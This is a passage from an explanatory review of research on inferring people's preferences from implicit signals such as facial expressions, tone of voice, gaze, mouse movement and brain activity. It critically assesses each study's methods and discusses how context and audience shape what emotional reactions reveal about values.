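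The neural network takes in a few seconds of facial movement and outputs a probability for each of the three rewards. Bayes' rule then combines many such outputs into a ranking:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here *m* is one of the six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three objects, *x* is the person's reaction and *q* is the reward event. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and the network estimates from the person's face a 60% chance that this earned 6 dollars, 25% that it lost 1 and 15% that it lost 5. The probability that passengers are the objects worth 6 dollars rises from one third to 60%. If the next passenger gets the same reaction, it rises to 81%. Several ambiguous reactions can therefore produce a fairly confident answer, but if the person always grins when losing money, that answer would be wrong and the system's confidence in it would be just as high.

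On held-out recordings from the same 17 people, the network ranked the objects significantly better than chance. The researchers also tried it live, with the taxi changing its driving in response to new viewers' faces. The pandemic had closed the lab, so the viewers were ten unpaid friends at home. The taxi finished with a positive score in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving. Finally, the researchers applied the network to reactions to a robot arm sorting cans for recycling, a task that was not in its training data. After they averaged the reactions across viewers, the network's ranking of eight arm movements agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70).

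Smiles were nearly useless as feedback. They made up a large share of the participants' gestures but accompanied good and bad events about equally, whereas frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones. Cui and colleagues note that several earlier systems had treated a smile as approval, but that rule would have taught this taxi very little. The finding may be specific to the game, but it is a good reason to learn from data which expressions matter.

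### Tone of voice

A voice may add information even when the words are fixed. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) studied prosody, the features of speech such as pitch, loudness and rhythm. In each of 14 pairs of people, one person taught a robot on a screen to carry a nut to a squirrel without hitting bombs, using only the words "yes" and "no". The researchers asked the teachers to speak as they would to a two-year-old and told them that the robot would respond to how they spoke. The other person was actually steering the robot, and could hear the teacher but saw only an empty grid.

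The ground truth was how good each move was, which the researchers measured by its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total score if the robot makes move *a* in situation *s* and plays perfectly afterwards. V(s) is the expected total score if it also makes the best move in *s*. If the best move leads to a total of 10 and the robot makes one that leads to 7, the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is −3.

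Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes", but this adds little because the words already tell them apart. Loudness tracked the quality of the moves for only three teachers, and one of those gave the most emphatic praise to bad moves. Across the group there was no reliable link between loudness and quality. Knierim and colleagues then scaled each teacher's tone in four of the sessions to that person's normal speaking voice. For three of those four teachers, a learning program that used both words and tone chose more of the best moves than one that used words alone. This suggests that a system would have to adjust to each teacher's voice, but four people are too few to be sure.

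In a second study, one person played three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no" aloud. The game score was the ground truth. In Seaquest, a higher-pitched "no" correlated with worse results (−0.77). The link was weaker in Space Invaders and not significant in Ms. Pac-Man. Programs that learned from the recordings scored higher in all three games when they used the speech. In Space Invaders, the score rose from 1,235 to 1,781. But the comparison programs used no speech, so the gain may have come from the words alone and not the tone.

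### Eyes and mice on chatbot answers

More recent studies have applied the same idea to people reading a chatbot's answers, using where they look and how they move the mouse as implicit feedback. These signals reveal more about attention than emotion.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read pairs of answers in front of an eye tracker and picked the better one. They spent slightly longer per word on the rejected answers, by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected answer took longer per word in roughly 58 of every 100 pairs. Longer words don't explain this, because they were more common in the preferred answers.

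Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took their ground-truth labels, "preferred" and "rejected", from an existing public dataset rather than from these readers' choices, because developers would use those labels when training a chatbot. They were therefore comparing one group's eye movements with another group's preferences, which may have hidden a stronger link between readers' eye movements and their own opinions.

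Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the readers themselves. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to question chatbots about topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 question-and-answer interactions from 59 workers. Software recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 cases the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better, and this stated preference was used as the ground truth.

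A model that used only the text of the question and answers correctly predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%. It relied heavily on how long people spent on an answer and how far they read, because people tend to finish the answers they like.

Part of this improvement may be an artefact, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all of their data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. The real figure could lie between 61% and the reported accuracy, since discarding useless features can also legitimately help a model.

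The workers spent longer on answers they liked, while the lab readers in the other study spent longer per word on answers that others had rejected. Both findings could hold if people read a good answer quickly to the end but struggle through a few sentences of a bad one and give up.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned eight small language models with the predicted preferences. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions that also used mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, possibly because webcam estimates of gaze are noisy. Mouse data is probably more useful for long answers because people have to scroll through them. The workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11, but these required a different training method because they came without a measure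 of confidence.

### Short-term targets and nothing to hide

All of these studies measure agreement with a target that somebody could record within minutes. Such a target is enough for many machines. For example, someone who wants her cans in the recycling bin is unlikely to change her mind on reflection, so a robot can learn this preference from her nods.

But even in a simple game, the score may not reflect what a person wants. Once the Mario program had learned to run to the right, which earned the most points, museum visitors began teaching it other things, such as picking up mushrooms. The mushrooms were worth no points, and the program's score fell. Perhaps these visitors simply wanted it to pick up mushrooms, in which case the lower score doesn't show that they taught it badly.

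None of the studies tested whether a system could detect hidden feelings, and the experiments gave people little reason to hide them. The taxi's viewers sat in an isolated room with money at stake and no one there to prompt politeness. In the disappointing-gift experiment, preschoolers smiled more when the experimenter was there. A system trained on people sitting alone would be badly prepared for a dinner guest who smiles at the cook out of politeness. The museum visitors posed for the camera, but the researchers had asked them to match their faces to the keys, so a posed smile still meant approval.

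In early trials by Knierim and colleagues, the robot followed a fixed path whatever its teacher said, and the researchers noticed that teachers' voices became less expressive. They fixed this by having a person control the robot. A flat voice in those trials could mean that the teacher had stopped caring or only that she had stopped showing it, so a system that always treated it as indifference would sometimes be wrong. Cui and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that people who know a robot adapts to their reactions may fake them to control it. They worry about this for a hospital robot that has to get through busy corridors without disrupting anyone, but they did not test it.

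No one asked the participants later whether they still wanted what the machine had learned. Chang and colleagues came closest. They asked their workers to rate how much they knew about each topic before and after the conversation, which bears on whether the answers helped them, but left these ratings out of the analysis. If a worker lingers over an entertaining answer and skims an accurate one, a model trained on her mouse movements will favour the entertaining one.

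## Brain activity as evidence of preference

A dinner guest can smile at the cook even if she dislikes the food, but she can't choose how her brain responds to it. Brain activity comes before any outward display, so researchers hope it will reveal preferences that people hide, misreport or have never put into words. Economists have tested the idea on people with a financial reason to lie.

### Making honesty pay

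Suppose the residents of a building are deciding whether to hire a security guard. Everyone would be safer, including those who paid nothing. If each person's share of the bill depends on how much they say the guard is worth to them, they all have a reason to understate that value, and the building may go without a guard the residents would have paid for. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Ideal rules would fund the guard exactly when he is worth the cost, make honesty everyone's best strategy, cover the bill, and leave nobody expecting to lose. A theorem from the 1970s shows that no rules can do all of this if they rely only on what people report.

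Krajbich and his colleagues got around the theorem by adding a brain scan in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (2009). Ten people each played 50 rounds in an fMRI scanner. In each round, a participant joined a group of 5 to 25 and saw what an abstract public good was worth to them, either a low amount (up to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). The good cost $5 per member. Participants then reported a high or low value, and the group got the good only if the reported values added up to more than the cost.

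The researchers later used software to guess each participant's value from brain activity recorded while the amount was on the screen. Participants paid a higher tax if the value they reported didn't match the guess.

A simplified version shows why this works. Say a lie would save someone *s* dollars, a mismatch costs a fine of *F*, and the software is right with probability *p*. An honest person pays the fine with probability 1 − *p* and a liar pays it with probability *p*, so honesty is cheaper on average when

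(2p − 1)F > s

At 60% accuracy, the fine has to be more than five times what the lie would save. Software that is only slightly better than guessing can therefore keep people honest, although it will fine honest people 40% of the time. Under the experiment's more elaborate rules, honesty was the best strategy for everyone if the software was right more than 55% of the time.

The researchers told participants that the software had been 60% accurate in an earlier experiment. Participants with a high value reported it truthfully 99.5% of the time, and those with a low value 96.5% of the time. The scheme produced 93% of the benefit that a government with full information could have achieved, compared with 23% for the best rules without a scanner.

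The software was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it may have been no better than chance. Participants didn't know this, because they got no feedback during the experiment. They guessed afterwards that it had been right 64% of the time, and this belief kept them honest. A convincing fake scanner might have worked just as well until someone discovered it was fake.

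Krajbich and his colleagues acknowledge that the scheme could fail if people were able to interfere with the measurement. Their participants had no reason to try, because honest people earned more under the rules when the software was more accurate.

The values were also unusually simple, since the experimenters assigned them and the software only had to distinguish responses to large and small dollar amounts. Antonio Rangel, who co-wrote the study, suggested in a Caltech article that a government might one day scan a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote. Those scans would have to measure values that people already had, and 56% accuracy would be far too low.

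For value learning, the best feature of this scheme is that people still report what they want, and the scan is used only to discourage lying. But outside an experiment, someone's considered preference may honestly differ from their first reaction. A taxpayer might feel nothing at the thought of a flood barrier, decide after reading about floods that it is worth a lot to her, and be fined under the scheme for saying so.

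### Predicting choices from a scan

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (a 2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2014), Smith, Bernheim and colleagues tried to predict what people would choose before they knew they had a choice to make. Economists often need to predict choices about options that don't exist yet. Asking people is unreliable because they tend to overstate what they would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous.

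Participants lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to choose between the snacks in 50 pairs, and one of these choices was carried out. For each participant, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 48 of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the other two, then repeated this with different pairs left out.

Brain activity predicted choices significantly better than chance for just over half of the participants. The reported success rate of 68.2% seems to cover only these people, so the rate for all participants was presumably lower.

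The researchers checked whether the models' probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that people choose a snack 70% of the time when the model gives it a 70% chance. Good calibration isn't enough, because a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't predict which snack people will choose. When the predicted probability rose by 10 percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about 8, so the models were informative but slightly overconfident.

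Smith and colleagues did not test whether the scans added anything to what people could have told them. This matters because asking people how much they like crisps is much cheaper than scanning their brains.

They also use "preference" in the economist's sense of what someone would choose. If a dieter picks the crisps and wishes she had picked the apple, a model that predicted the crisps was right about her choice, but its prediction doesn't show which snack she would endorse choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, because even perfect predictions of behaviour don't determine which parts of it express values. When people's answers to hypothetical questions are more virtuous than their choices, economists treat the difference as bias in the answers, but the answers may sometimes be closer to people's considered preferences.

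### From an error response to a reward

Engineers training a robot often need to know only whether the person watching thinks it has just made a mistake, and EEG can help detect this. An error-related potential is a brief change in scalp voltage after someone perceives an error, including one made by a machine. It occurs automatically, so the person doesn't have to stop and press a button.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turn this response into a reward in two steps. A decoder, which here is a small neural network, takes two seconds of EEG and outputs the probability *p* that the person has perceived an error. The reward is then

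r = 1 − p

If the decoder gives an 80% chance that the person saw an error, the robot receives a reward of 0.2, and if it gives 10%, the robot receives 0.9. The robot combines this with other rewards and penalties, such as a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for hitting something. Using the probability instead of a simple yes or no preserves the decoder's uncertainty, so a doubtful reading gives a middling reward.

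Kim and colleagues trained their decoder on public EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot behave unexpectedly. It was 70% to 90% accurate for most participants. The researchers then used the recordings to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of its attempts. An arm that received only basic rewards for success and penalties for collisions never succeeded, while one with a detailed reward written by engineers succeeded 54% of the time.

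Kim and colleagues call the 39% comparable to the 54%, which overstates the similarity. Still, the improvement from zero suggests that an imperfect error signal can be very useful when a robot otherwise gets almost no feedback.

None of the 12 people saw the simulated arm, because the researchers trained it on earlier recordings. The experiment therefore tests whether a signal of this quality can train a robot, but doesn't show how anyone would have reacted to this one. The EEG-trained arm took less direct routes than the arm with the detailed reward, which the researchers attribute to people usually preferring that a robot keep well clear of obstacles. But nobody asked the participants which routes they preferred, and the arm may have been less skilled. A master's thesis by Kim (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same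 method and the same 12 people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Slower signals from blood flow

EEG is sensitive to movement and electrical noise. An fNIRS headband tolerates movement better and is fairly easy to wear. However, the blood flow changes it measures lag about five to seven seconds behind the event.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded fNIRS signals from 25 people who either watched or steered a program that moved a block with a robot arm, landed a spacecraft or played Flappy Bird. When people were only watching, the researchers made the program perform badly some of the time. They then trained decoders to infer from the signals how well the program was doing, using either two levels (good or bad) or three (good, bad or terrible).

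The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect decoder. When the decoders had been trained on data from the same people, the average F1 score was 0.67 for two levels and 0.46 for three. The ranges below cover the different tasks.

| | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| People in the training data | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
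| New people | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| New people, after calibration | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |

The decoders were about as accurate as guessing, or less accurate, for people whose data was not used in training. Calibrating them with a fifth of a new person's data helped, but for two levels the result was still only slightly better than chance. The scores for people whose data was used in training may be too high, because the researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows of a few seconds. If neighbouring windows ended up in both the training and the test data, the decoders were tested partly on data used to train them.

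In July 2026, the group reported using such decoders, with recordings from 21 people, to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*). They tried feeding the decoder's output into three parts of the learning process. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to choose which past experiences the robot trained on more often helped a little. Using it to adjust the robot's Q-values, or estimates of total future reward, helped most.

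The gain shrank when the researchers added random errors to the decoder's output, and they take this as evidence that the brain signal caused the gain. But they had trained the decoder to reproduce labels showing how close each action was to the best one, so a more accurate decoder also gives the robot a more accurate copy of those labels. The researchers concede that the labels are "not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment." Some participants in the 2025 study said watching the spacecraft and the bird was boring, so they may not have cared whether the bird hit a pipe.

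### Pictures and conversations

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, asked people for their own opinions. Their system is meant for people who have difficulty speaking or typing, such as those with the motor neuron disease ALS. It shows the user an AI-generated picture and decodes from EEG whether they are satisfied. If not, a language model rewrites the prompt based on the picture, and the system generates another.

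Ten healthy volunteers, about 21 years old on average, each rated 130 pictures in a laboratory. The best decoder matched their ratings 80.68% of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the pictures, users found 65% satisfactory on the first attempt and 92% after the EEG-guided revisions.

It's unclear how much of this improvement came from the EEG. The signal only determines whether the system tries again, and the language model has to guess what was wrong. For example, if the prompt is for seven ice cubes and three coins, a model that can count will correct the picture without the EEG. Zhang and colleagues compare the final pictures with the first ones, but a better test would compare them with pictures the language model revised the same number of times without EEG.

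To get reliable labels, the researchers also had each volunteer rate every picture twice in quick succession and discarded the trials in which the two ratings differed. But this removed the cases in which someone was torn or changed their mind, where a first reaction is most likely to differ from a considered preference.

Timing is another difficulty. The researchers took the EEG from a two-second window that ended 0.3 seconds before the volunteer pressed a button to give a rating. A user who can't press a button would need another way to mark that moment.

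Conversation makes timing even harder. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) tested whether decoders trained on simple laboratory tasks still work when people talk to an AI system. They tested one decoder for mental workload and another for agreement, each with only two people.

The workload decoder was trained on the brain activity of two people as they alternated between mental subtraction and relaxing. It distinguished the two states 68% of the time for one person and 81% for the other. Both then took part in a spelling contest run by an AI voice, with words ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". The first person's decoded workload rose steadily over the ten rounds. The second person's rose until about round seven and then fell, with no statistically significant trend overall.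 The researchers suggest that this person may have given up once the words got too hard.

The agreement decoder was trained on brain activity from two people as they watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target. It was 67% accurate for one person and 64% for the other. The AI voice then read them sentences with more or less expected endings, such as "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." The decoder's output fluctuated throughout the conversation and showed no clear response to the final words.

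The workload decoder transferred partly to a more natural task and the agreement decoder did not, but four people are too few for a firm conclusion. Mihić Zidar and colleagues think the agreement decoder may need to know which moments matter, and that a jump in the wrong direction may not be much like an odd word. A listener can also be surprised by "mold" without disagreeing with anything. None of the robot or image studies tested its system in everyday life.

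The workload decoder's training also shows that people have some control over their EEG. During the relaxing phases, the researchers asked participants to think of a pleasant memory, and they evidently could, because the decoder detected a difference. Someone who wanted to seem busy could likewise do mental arithmetic, although people have less practice at managing their brain activity than at managing their smiles.

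### One region, many mental states

Even if evaluative judgement activates a brain region, activity there doesn't necessarily mean judgement, because many other mental processes may activate the region too. Researchers often infer a mental process from the location of a brain signal, which is known as reverse inference. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined this practice in 2006. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that their decoder's accuracy fell from 80.68% to 75.88% when they removed the electrodes over the front of the head. They took this as evidence that the decoder relies on evaluative judgement, because other studies have linked frontal regions to it.

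Bayes' rule shows how much the activity tells you. If M is a mental state and A is activity in a region, then

P(M | A) = P(A | M)P(M) / [P(A | M)P(M) + P(A | not M)P(not M)]

Suppose a region is active in 80% of the moments when someone feels pleasure and in 40% of all other moments, and that the person feels pleasure 20% of the time. The chance that activity indicates pleasure is

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

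Activity in the brain region raises the probability of pleasure from 20% to 33%, but pleasure is still the less likely explanation. If the region were active in only 5% of moments without pleasure, the probability would be 80%. The inference depends on how selective the region is, which researchers can't measure by studying only moments of pleasure.

A trained decoder avoids part of this problem because researchers can measure how often it is right instead of assuming what a brain region does. But the same rule explains why good laboratory results may not hold elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying pictures. Suppose a decoder that is right 80% of the time for both kinds is used on someone who dislikes only one picture in ten. Out of 100 pictures, it correctly flags 8 of the 10 she dislikes and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 she likes, so only 31% of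 its flags are correct. These errors do little harm if the system just draws another picture, but they would matter a great deal if it were inferring what she cares about.

The decoder is also limited to the labels its designers gave it. If those are "satisfied" and "unsatisfied", it will assign one of them to a user who is hungry or thinking about work. The fNIRS studies may have a version of this problem. Researchers often use fNIRS to measure mental workload, and people may have to concentrate harder when a game is going wrong, so a decoder that seems to detect disapproval could be detecting effort.

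### Wanting without liking

Even if a decoder could reliably show that someone's brain was responding to a reward, the response could reflect either wanting or liking. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes wanting, the pull that makes an animal pursue something, from liking, the pleasure of getting it.

Wanting and liking usually go together, but experiments can separate them. Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. The rats stopped feeding themselves. Yet when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats made the same licking movements that healthy rats make when they taste something sweet. They seemed to like the sugar without wanting it. In other experiments, extra dopamine made animals work harder for sweet food without any sign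 that they enjoyed it more. Something similar may happen in addiction, when people still strongly want a drug that gives them little pleasure.

These experiments measured liking by the rats' facial expressions. Rats have no reason to feign enjoyment out of politeness, so their expressions may be better evidence of pleasure than those of people, who sometimes do.

This distinction complicates reading values from the brain's reward system. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report that seems to cover the same 25 people, mentions an intrinsic "reward function" in the human dopamine system as background to its approach. But Berridge's results link dopamine more closely to pull than to pleasure. The main dopamine-producing cells are also too deep in the brain for light from an fNIRS headband to reach, so the headband can at best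 detect indirect effects. Sotala's account of values is based on liking, so it would need a different measurement.

The snack experiment has the same limitation. After making their choices, participants rated how much they liked each snack, but the models learned to predict the choices. Such a model would not distinguish a snack that people enjoy from one they can't resist if people picked both.

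### What each signal tracks

As with the face-reading models, what a decoder measures depends mostly on what it was trained to predict, although it may also have learned to detect anything that regularly accompanied that target.

| Signal | What the decoder learned to predict | What it probably tracks |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI while people saw a dollar amount | Whether the amount was high or low | The amount at stake |
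| fMRI while people looked at snacks | Which snack they later chose | Pull |
| Error-related potential | Whether a robot had made an error | Perceived error, and perhaps surprise |
| fNIRS during games and robot tasks | How well the program was performing | Error by the task's standard, possibly mixed with workload |
| EEG while people looked at generated pictures | Whether they said they were satisfied | A quick judgement, largely about errors in following the prompt |
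| EEG during mental arithmetic | Arithmetic or rest | Workload |
| EEG while people watched a cursor | A jump towards or away from the target | Error relative to an assigned goal, and perhaps surprise |

None of these decoders learned to predict pleasure. Satisfaction with a picture comes closest, but someone can be satisfied that a picture shows seven ice cubes without enjoying it.

Error and surprise are easy to confuse because mistakes are usually unexpected. But people are also surprised when things go better than expected, as when a clumsy robot suddenly does something clever. A system that treated surprise as disapproval would teach the robot not to do it again. To separate error from surprise, researchers would need to include pleasant surprises in the training data.

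Even a genuine error response doesn't show what the error was. If the dinner guest wore an EEG cap, it might record such a response just after her first bite. The dish may have tasted wrong to her, or she may have noticed that she smiled a moment too late. To tell which, a system would have to know what she expected from the dish and what she was trying to do for the cook.

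## The view that a reaction must be read through a model of the person

Some researchers think no emotional signal, from the brain or anywhere else, can be interpreted on its own. In their view, a smile or a racing heart is evidence of a person's values only when combined with what the person knows, might want and feels free to show.

People make this kind of inference all the time. If a friend smiles after losing his job, we use what we know about him to decide whether he hated the job or is hiding his distress. Most of the research comes from cognitive scientists who want to explain how people read one another. A value-learning system could borrow their method, but it would also need its conclusions to be true, and these researchers mostly didn't test whether they were.

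### Running appraisal backwards

According to appraisal theory, emotions arise when people compare events with their goals. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) argue in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* that people apply an informal version of this theory to each other. Suppose Bob knows that Sally wants a promotion and hears that she has had a glowing performance review. He will predict that she is happy. If he knows that she wasn't expecting the review, he will predict that she is also surprised.

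People can also use this knowledge in reverse, to infer what someone believes and wants from the emotion she shows. Psychologists call this reverse appraisal. If someone opens a present and looks surprised and happy, she probably wasn't expecting it and probably likes it. An observer who saw her face but not the present could not tell what she liked.

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

P(values | expression, event, context) ∝ P(expression | values, event, context) × P(values)

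The last term is how likely the observer thought these values were before seeing the person's face. The term before it is how likely someone with these values would be to show this expression, given what happened and who was watching. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate set of values, then scales the results so that they add to 1.

In a constructed example, a guest smiles while eating a dish. Before dinner, she was as likely to like the dish as to dislike it. If she likes it, the probability that she smiles is 0.9. If she dislikes it, that probability is 0.1 when she is eating alone and 0.7 when the cook is at the table.

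| | Smile if she likes it | Smile if she dislikes it | Chance that she likes it, given the smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90 |
| Cook present | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.56 |

Her smile is nearly conclusive evidence that she likes the dish when she is alone, but almost no evidence when the cook is there. In front of the cook, not smiling is more informative than smiling, because it lowers the chance that she likes the dish to 25%.

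Ong and colleagues include the felt emotion as a separate step. They write *x* for the expression, *o* for the outcome of the event, *b* and *d* for the person's beliefs and desires, and *e* for the emotion:

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) × Σₑ P(x | e) P(e | b, d, o)

The sum runs over every emotion the person might be feeling. This separates two questions that the shorter formula merges: whether the dish would cause distaste in someone with these desires, and whether distaste would show on her face. The cook's presence affects only the second. But in this version the expression depends only on the emotion, so a system that used it at dinner would have to make P(x | e) depend on the audience too.

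The appraisal term, P(e | b, d, o), also has to include what the person expected. When Ong and colleagues asked people to judge how someone felt after a gamble, their judgements depended on both the amount won and how it compared with the gamble's expected value. Someone who wins $50 when $20 was likely should be happier than someone who wins $50 when $80 was likely. People also thought that a disappointing result would affect the gambler more than an equally large pleasant surprise. When the researchers showed people only the gambler's emotions and asked which outcome had occurred, Bayes' rule predicted their answers accurately.

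### What one face reveals, and what two reveal

A gambler obviously wants money, but in most situations an observer knows neither what a person wants nor what she believes, and has to infer both at once. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether people can do this.

The experiment used a fictional character called Grace, who hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and she believes either that he was on that plane or that he took a safe one. Participants learned whether John had survived, saw a photograph of Grace's face as she found out, and rated how plausible each of the four combinations of belief and desire was. The researchers had used morphing software to make Grace look pleased if she got what she wanted and upset if she didn't,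 with some surprise added if she had been wrong about the flight.

The 52 participants worked out what Grace wanted, but mostly couldn't tell what she had believed. They identified both in only two of the eight versions of the story. They made little use of the surprise in her face, although other people who saw the same faces without the story could recognize it. Perhaps the surprise only made her seem happier or more upset.

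In the next experiment, 57 people also saw Grace's face before she learned John's fate, and they identified the right combination of what she wanted and what she believed in all eight versions. If Grace looks pleased while she waits and upset when she hears that John is alive, she wanted him dead and thought he was on the plane. A viewer needs to see both expressions to detect her mistaken belief.

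Wu and colleagues compared these answers with a Bayesian model:

P(belief, desire | outcome, both faces) ∝ P(second face | belief, desire, outcome) × P(first face | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The researchers estimated the terms on the right by asking separate groups of people how plausible each belief and desire was, and how likely Grace would be to make each face. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' inferences at about 0.95, compared with 0.11 for a version that ignored her face.

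They also tried a regression that predicted the answer directly from features of the story and the face, without any model of Grace's mind. Across all their experiments, its predictions had a median correlation of 0.58 with people's answers in conditions it had not been trained on, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model. The mappings that the engineers make directly from faces to rewards may likewise not transfer to new situations. But the regression was simple and had only 33 training conditions, so a large neural network might do much better.

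The high correlations show that people reason roughly in line with Bayes' rule, given their own assumptions about emotion, but not that those assumptions are right. Grace is fictional, and the "correct" answer was whatever the researchers had in mind when they made her face. *Can People Guess What Happened to Others from Their Reactions?* (Pillai, Sheppard and Mitchell, 2012) used real people, filmed as they reacted to a researcher who behaved in one of four ways. From a short clip, 35 viewers could tell which of the four had happened. That is better evidence that reactions carry information about their causes, although identifying an event is easier than identifying a value.

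Grace also had no reason to hide her feelings, though someone hoping that a coworker has died would usually have one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people often mask their emotions around others and leave this to future research.

### Who else is in the room

Children learn to take the audience into account when they interpret a reaction. In *What do you really think?* (Wu and Schulz, 2017), children aged seven to ten saw a character react to an event one way in front of another person and a different way behind that person's back. The children used the private expression to infer what the character wanted and the public one to infer what the other person wanted, and they got better at this with age.

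The second inference is more surprising because it uses an expression that may be fake. Wu and Schulz (2019) point out in *Understanding Social Display Rules* that an expression disguising someone's feelings can still reveal what her audience would like. An observer learns little about the guest's taste in food from her smile, but the smile suggests that the cook hopes she will enjoy the meal and that she knows this. If her face falls when the cook goes to fetch the wine, an observer can use the two expressions together to infer what she and the cook each want.

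This seems harder than noticing that someone changed her mind about an event. *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017) describes an experiment in which 122 children, with an average age of five, saw a character's face before and after an outcome, much as in the second Grace experiment. When her expression changed from pleased to upset or the reverse, the older children could work out both what she wanted and what she had believed. When it stayed the same, children could work out what she wanted, but not reliably what she had believed. Adults could work out both in either case.

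Current AI models still have trouble accounting for how an audience affects the emotions people show. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,746 questions about 646 videos of social situations. In one video, a customer tells a shoe-shop employee that he is about to steal the shoes he is wearing, because the shop has a policy against chasing thieves. The employee politely offers to find him a different size. According to the benchmark, the employee is surprised and anxious, but acts cheerful to stay professional and avoid a confrontation.

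Models that describe emotions from video did substantially worse than people on these questions, and a common mistake was to treat displayed behaviour as genuine feeling. A model making this mistake would describe the employee as having a pleasant conversation. Models built specifically for emotion generally did worse than general-purpose ones, perhaps because understanding the scene requires knowledge of jobs and shoplifting as well as faces. The benchmark's answers are interpretations, since annotators had to judge what people in the videos felt.

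### What the model of the person has to contain

An observer can infer a value only if it is among the candidates being considered. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters, even in a simple game about money.

They used "Split or Steal", the final round of a British television show. Two players promise each other, in front of an audience, to share a pot of money. Then each secretly chooses to split or steal. For a pot of $100,000, the results are:

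| | Other player splits | Other player steals |
|---|---|---|
| You split | $50,000 each | You get nothing, they get $100,000 |
| You steal | You get $100,000, they get nothing | Nobody gets anything |

Observers recruited online read about 20 players and predicted how strongly each would feel 20 emotions, including relief, envy and guilt. Houlihan and colleagues built a model that makes the same predictions in three steps.

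1. It infers the player's beliefs and preferences from the choice to split or steal, assuming that players choose what they expect to suit them best.
2. It works out how the result compares with what the player wanted and expected, and with what could have happened instead.
3. It converts these appraisals into emotions, using a conversion learned from observers' answers.

A version of the model in which players cared only about money could not explain the observers' predictions. The researchers had to add preferences for a fair outcome and a good reputation, which affected the predictions for nearly every emotion.

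The model predicts emotions from values, but inferring values from emotions also requires a model of this kind. Suppose a player steals the whole $100,000 and looks miserable. A system built on the assumption that people want only money can't explain her expression, and might infer that she had hoped for a bigger pot. A system that also accounts for fairness and reputation can consider guilt, or the thought of her neighbours watching. Earlier research on lotteries avoided this problem because lottery players make no choices and affect nobody else. But the lottery model also predicted the same emotions for every player with the same result.

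Houlihan and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of observers, and deliberately did not test whether either matched the players' real feelings. They do cite one study that used people's own reports, in which a classifier received ratings of 25 appraisals for each of 6,000 real-life events and had to pick which of 14 emotions the person had reported. It was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Appraisals clearly help, but even someone who knew how a person had appraised an event would often get the emotion wrong, and inferring the appraisals from the emotion can't be much more reliable.

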